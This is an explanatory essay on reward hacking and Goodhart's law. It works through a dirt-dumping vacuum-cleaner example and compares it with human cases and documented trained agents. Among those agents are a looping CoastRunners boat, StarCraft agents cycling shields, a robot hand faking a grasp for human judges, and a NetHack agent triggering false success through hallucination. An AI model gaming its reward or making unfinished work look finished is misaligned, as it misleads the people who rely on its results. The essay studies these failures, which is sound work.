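If nobody adds dirt, the total amount is fixed, so collecting more dirt always means leaving less behind. Once the agent can add dirt, it can raise its score without leaving the floor any cleaner. The dumping agent starts with 2 units on the floor, adds 998 and leaves 2, so it scores 2 + 998 − 2 = 998.

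David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) divided Goodhart's law into four variants, which Synthesis AI's *AI Safety II* treats as the classic taxonomy:

- **Regressional:** The proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest score partly picks lucky noise.
- **Extremal:** The proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range, but not at extreme values.
- **Causal:** The proxy and the goal normally go together, but someone can raise the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the goal.
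- **Adversarial:** Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy for their own ends.

The example best fits the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Dirt collected is a good sign of cleaning when the agent can't control the supply of dirt, but dumping raises the total by adding to that supply. The count is exact, so noise doesn't explain the failure. The adversarial variant requires an agent with a separate goal of its own, whereas this agent is pursuing the measure its designer gave it.

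The case for calling it extremal is better, since 998 is far beyond any score the robot could have reached in testing. But the measure already fails at much lower scores. Dumping the dirt and cleaning it up just once raises the score from 2 to 4, even though it leaves a square dirty for one step when it would otherwise have been clean.

In Neth's terms, dirt collected is a correlated proxy, meaning that the designer cares about one thing but scores another that usually accompanies it. Neth contrasts this with a subset proxy, which measures only some of the things the designer cares about. Neth discusses a model of subset proxies by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020), in which resources are limited and maximizing the proxy drives everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level.

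The vacuum cleaner doesn't go that far. The dumping agent's floor earns 1,499 clean-square points, while a floor that is never clean earns 0. The agent has to clean a square to collect dirt, so pursuing the proxy involves doing some of what the owner wants.

### An accurate count of the wrong thing

Dumping differs from reward tampering, in which an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores its score. A vacuum cleaner that added 998 to its own counter would be tampering, but one that dumps its dirt has really sucked up 998 units, so its counter is correct.

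Skalse and colleagues regard tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They also consider the boundary somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle penalize tampering if its effects show up in the state of the world. Still, designers need to fix the two problems differently. Better sensors and a protected counter would stop the vacuum cleaner from faking its score but would not reduce the reward it gets from dumping dirt.

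Awarding points for clean squares removes the reward for dumping dirt, but it relies on a person or device to judge correctly whether each square is clean. Osei used a cheap sensor that counts squares that don't look dirty, and the simulated cleaner put rugs over the dirt. Amodei and colleagues imagine the same problem with their office robot, which might close its eyes if its designer rewarded it for not seeing any messes.

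## Have people or trained systems done the same thing?

Like the vacuum cleaner, people have both brought in work from outside and undone work so they could do it again. Trained agents have also learned to repeat work for reward, but usually where the work reappears without their help.

### Rat tails in Hanoi

In 1902 French officials in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague into the city. Brown rats had settled in the new sewers, and residents of the French quarter reported rats climbing out of their toilets. The sewer workers refused to hunt them and went on strike. The city then offered a few cents for every rat tail delivered to a police station.

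In an interview with Franceschini, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, the historian Michael Vann describes finding about a hundred forms in a French archive that listed the rats killed in two districts between April and July 1902. The count began at a few hundred a day, often reached 7,000 to 14,000, and on one day passed 20,000. Then it fell to zero, and nothing in the file explained why.

Vann worked out the rest from other archives, memoirs and medical records. He told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that the officials paid for tails because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall. After about three months, they discovered live rats without tails just outside Hanoi. People in suburban villages were farming rats, cutting off their tails and letting them go to breed. Others smuggled rats into the city from all over Tonkin, in northern Vietnam.

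The smugglers acted like the agent in the 1995 footnote, which brings in a load of dirt each morning to clean up. The farmers instead bred new rats. Neither case quite matches dumping, where the agent cleans up the same dirt again, because nobody can sell a rat's only tail twice. Paying for tails also made farming easier, since a tail does not prove that the rat is dead. If the city had insisted on whole rats, farmers could still have bred them for the bounty, but they would have had to kill the ones they sold.

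The officials wanted fewer rats in Hanoi and could in principle have paid for that. But that would have required counting live rats in the sewers, which is much harder than counting tails, just as inspecting a floor is harder than weighing dirt.

Unlike the vacuum cleaner, the villagers had a goal of their own, which makes this an adversarial case of Goodhart's law. Vann describes them as outsmarting the colonial state. Both interviews rest on Vann's research, so they are not independent evidence.

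### A child with a toy brush

The closest human match is a story that Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, tells Wiblin and Harris (2021) in *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*. The young daughter of Tom Griffiths, Christian's friend and co-author, swept some mess off the floor with a toy brush and pan and put it in the trash. Griffiths praised her sweeping, and she promptly dumped the trash back onto the floor to sweep it up again and get the same praise.

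This is one family anecdote, told secondhand, and Christian doesn't say how many times she did it. But it has every part of the textbook's example, including the dumping. Christian also gives the same advice as the textbook when he says Griffiths should have praised how clean the floor was rather than the sweeping.

That advice is easy to misapply. Suppose Griffiths says "What a clean floor!" each time his daughter finishes sweeping, and otherwise says nothing about it. He is now praising the state of the floor, but she can still earn a second compliment by dumping the trash and sweeping again, because he praises the floor only when it becomes clean. To remove the incentive, he would have to keep admiring the floor while she left it alone, as the clean-square measure does by awarding points at every step.

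### Do people usually reward in this way?

Griffiths's mistake is common, at least among people training imaginary dogs. Ho, Cushman and colleagues tested whether people give rewards that a learner could collect forever by going in circles in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019).

Their virtual yard is a three-by-three grid. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. The dog should follow the path to the house and stay out of the garden. In the first experiment, 39 people each watched 24 different dogs make one move apiece, which covered every possible move from every tile. They responded to each move on a sliding scale:

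- −1 for a mild but uncomfortable shock
- −0.5 for a scolding
- 0 for doing nothing
- +0.5 for praise
- +1 for a few treats

The researchers then calculated the reward a dog would get for walking up the path, turning back through the garden and returning to its starting point. The lap takes six moves. Three follow the path, two go into or through the garden, and one leaves it. If a teacher gives +1 for each correct move and −1 for each wrong one, the dog gains 4 points for following the path and leaving the garden, and loses 2 for the other moves. It gains 2 points per lap, so it can keep collecting points without entering the house.

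The participants were less generous than that, but the average lap still earned 1.20 points. An earlier report on the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), found that 36 of the 39 participants gave a net reward for this lap.

The participants seem to have thought that a dog would put up with two scoldings for the sake of later praise. When Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, 35 of the 39 said it would.

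People created these loops in two main ways. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. A dog trained this second way could earn rewards by walking back and forth on the path, without ever entering the garden.

The type of feedback made little difference. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half used only physical feedback (shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits) and half used only scolding and praise. In the physical group, 36 of 40 people produced at least one loop that earned a net reward, as did 35 of 40 in the verbal group.

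People did become less generous as a dog improved. In another experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted the dog to get better and then, on the last day, to walk the lap through the garden. The lap still earned 0.67 points on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a net reward. When a different group of 41 people saw seven days of perfect behavior before the lap, the average fell to 0.19, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. But these people were still rewarding steps along the path, so other loops that earned points may have remained.

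Ho and colleagues explain the results by saying that a learner can treat a reward as a payment to collect as often as possible, or as a message that the last move was right. A dog that takes "Good dog!" as a message will work out that it should follow the path to the house, while a dog that takes it as a payment should keep walking in circles. On this reading, Griffiths meant his praise as a message, but his daughter took it as a payment.

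These experiments tested the teachers. The dogs followed a script, so none discovered and exploited a loop. In a third set of experiments, people taught real learning algorithms, including some that maximized reward, so the teachers had a chance to notice and correct the problem. Ho and colleagues conclude from all three sets that people have a strong bias toward using rewards as messages. A program that maximizes human approval may therefore find loops to exploit even when the person giving it knows exactly what they want.

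### Work that comes back by itself

The best-known example of such a loop in a trained system comes from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

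*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the boat in a collection of 26 surprising results from AI research. The boat does not do quite the same thing as the vacuum cleaner, because the game replaces the targets and the agent only has to wait for them. A vacuum cleaner that did the same would stay near a shedding dog and ignore the other rooms.

Another case in the collection is closer to the vacuum cleaner example. In 2019 Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues built a set of training battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each soldier. They rewarded the agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields, but some enemies have shields that slowly recover. Samvelyan recalls that the agents let these shields recover and then damaged them again "in a cycle", instead of finishing the enemies off when they could.

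Suppose an enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing it immediately earns 150 points. Wearing down the shield and letting it recover five times before the kill earns an extra 5 × 50 = 250 points, for a total of 400. Deducting a point for every shield point that recovers would cancel the extra reward, just as deducting points for dumped dirt does for the vacuum cleaner.

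The agents don't repair the shields themselves, so this isn't quite dumping either, but they keep work available by sparing an enemy they could have killed. The boat doesn't face that choice, because its targets come back whatever it does.

Dharna and colleagues describe two looser relatives:

- **NetHack:** In a 2021 competition based on this dungeon game, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters, because kills raised their score. They neglected the game's real goal, which is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface.
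- **Pokémon Red:** A programmer rewarded an agent for seeing new screens, to encourage it to explore. It stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing slightly different pictures. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem.

In all four games, the environment supplies new work for the agent. The simulated bicycle from 1998 is closer to the vacuum cleaner's dumping in one respect, because the agent undid its own progress.

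### When the floor only looks clean

Osei's simulated cleaner shows what can go wrong with the textbook's remedy when the score comes from a cheap sensor. The room is a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and a disposal bin. The agent can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug, and it can carry only one unit of dirt at a time. The sensor counts the cells that are empty or covered, so its reading starts at 20 and can reach 24.

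Before training anything, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them in 20 random rooms. One covered all the dirt it found, and the other carried dirt to the bin. Their average sensor scores were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, even though the first delivered nothing to the bin and the second delivered an average of 3.6 of the four units.

Osei then trained an agent on the sensor's reward for 500 rounds of 40 steps each. The trained agent scored 23, used the rug twice and delivered nothing. These figures are off by one somewhere, because a rise from 20 to 23 means that three cells stopped looking dirty, and Osei accounts for only two.

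Another agent received a penalty of 2 each time it used the rug and the same penalty if it was still holding dirt at the end of a round. It also scored 23, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four units. The published totals imply that it was still holding a third unit when the round ended, although Osei says it did not do this.

Osei proves that in this room

rise in sensor score = units delivered + units covered or still held at the end

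The penalty makes hiding dirt score worse than leaving it on the floor. Leaving aside the bonuses that guide the agent around the room, each unit delivered earns 1 point, each unit covered or kept earns 1 − 2 = −1, and each unit left on the floor earns 0.

The penalty requires information that the sensor doesn't provide. The designer has to detect each time the agent puts down a rug, and a designer who can do that could count covered cells as dirty instead. Osei also had to know about the two tricks to penalize them.

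We can't tell from this experiment how much the penalty would achieve alone, because the penalized agent also trained for 800 rounds instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from recorded examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote those examples, and the penalized agent's deliveries fell back toward those of the agent without penalties.

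Both agents trained in a single room layout, and Osei makes no claim about other layouts. Osei's "true" reward gives one point for each disposal. This event-based measure is safe only because the agent in this room can't drop dirt on the floor or take it back out of the bin, which rules out the textbook's trick.

People can be as easy to fool as Osei's sensor. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2017 experiment in which human judges compared video clips of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. Like the rugs, the trick makes unfinished work look finished rather than creating new work, and a measure based on the state of the world is as vulnerable to it as any other.

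### Would a trained agent find the trick?

The textbook's agent maximizes its expected score by definition, but a trained agent might not. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tendencies led the agent to act as it did, and is not necessarily the agent's goal. An agent that has never tried dumping has received no reward for it, so it might never learn to dump, even though dumping would score best.

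Some of the evidence supports Turner. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned Minecraft by imitating videos of human players and were then trained on rewards for obtaining items. A glitch let an agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it and still be rewarded. An agent that had imitated a broad range of human play learned to use the glitch, while one that had imitated only the first few minutes of games did not. The reward had the same flaw for both, so the difference came from what they had learned beforehand. Osei's agent also needed examples of honest cleaning, and a better reward did not guarantee that it would learn to behave better.

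But an agent can get stuck in a loop without wanting points, if it finds the loop by accident and training reinforces it. This is enough to explain the boat and the StarCraft agents. So Turner's argument makes the vacuum cleaner's behavior less certain, but not unlikely. How likely it is depends partly on how hard the trick is to find by accident.

In the two-square world, an agent can easily discover by chance that dumping dirt and sucking it up again earns a reward. It has five actions (Left, Right, Suck, Dump and doing nothing), so if it picks one at random at each step, any two consecutive actions have a 1 in 25 chance of being Dump and then Suck. This will happen about 40 times in 1,000 steps. The pair earns a reward whenever the bag has dirt in it, so training can reinforce that sequence.

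Other tricks take much longer to find. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack task in which the agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that was recorded as succeeding 40 percent of the time, which no earlier method had managed. Inspection showed that it was staying on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations. Hallucinating makes monsters on the screen keep changing appearance, and when one next to the agent looked like the Oracle, the program recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs found it because it explored better.
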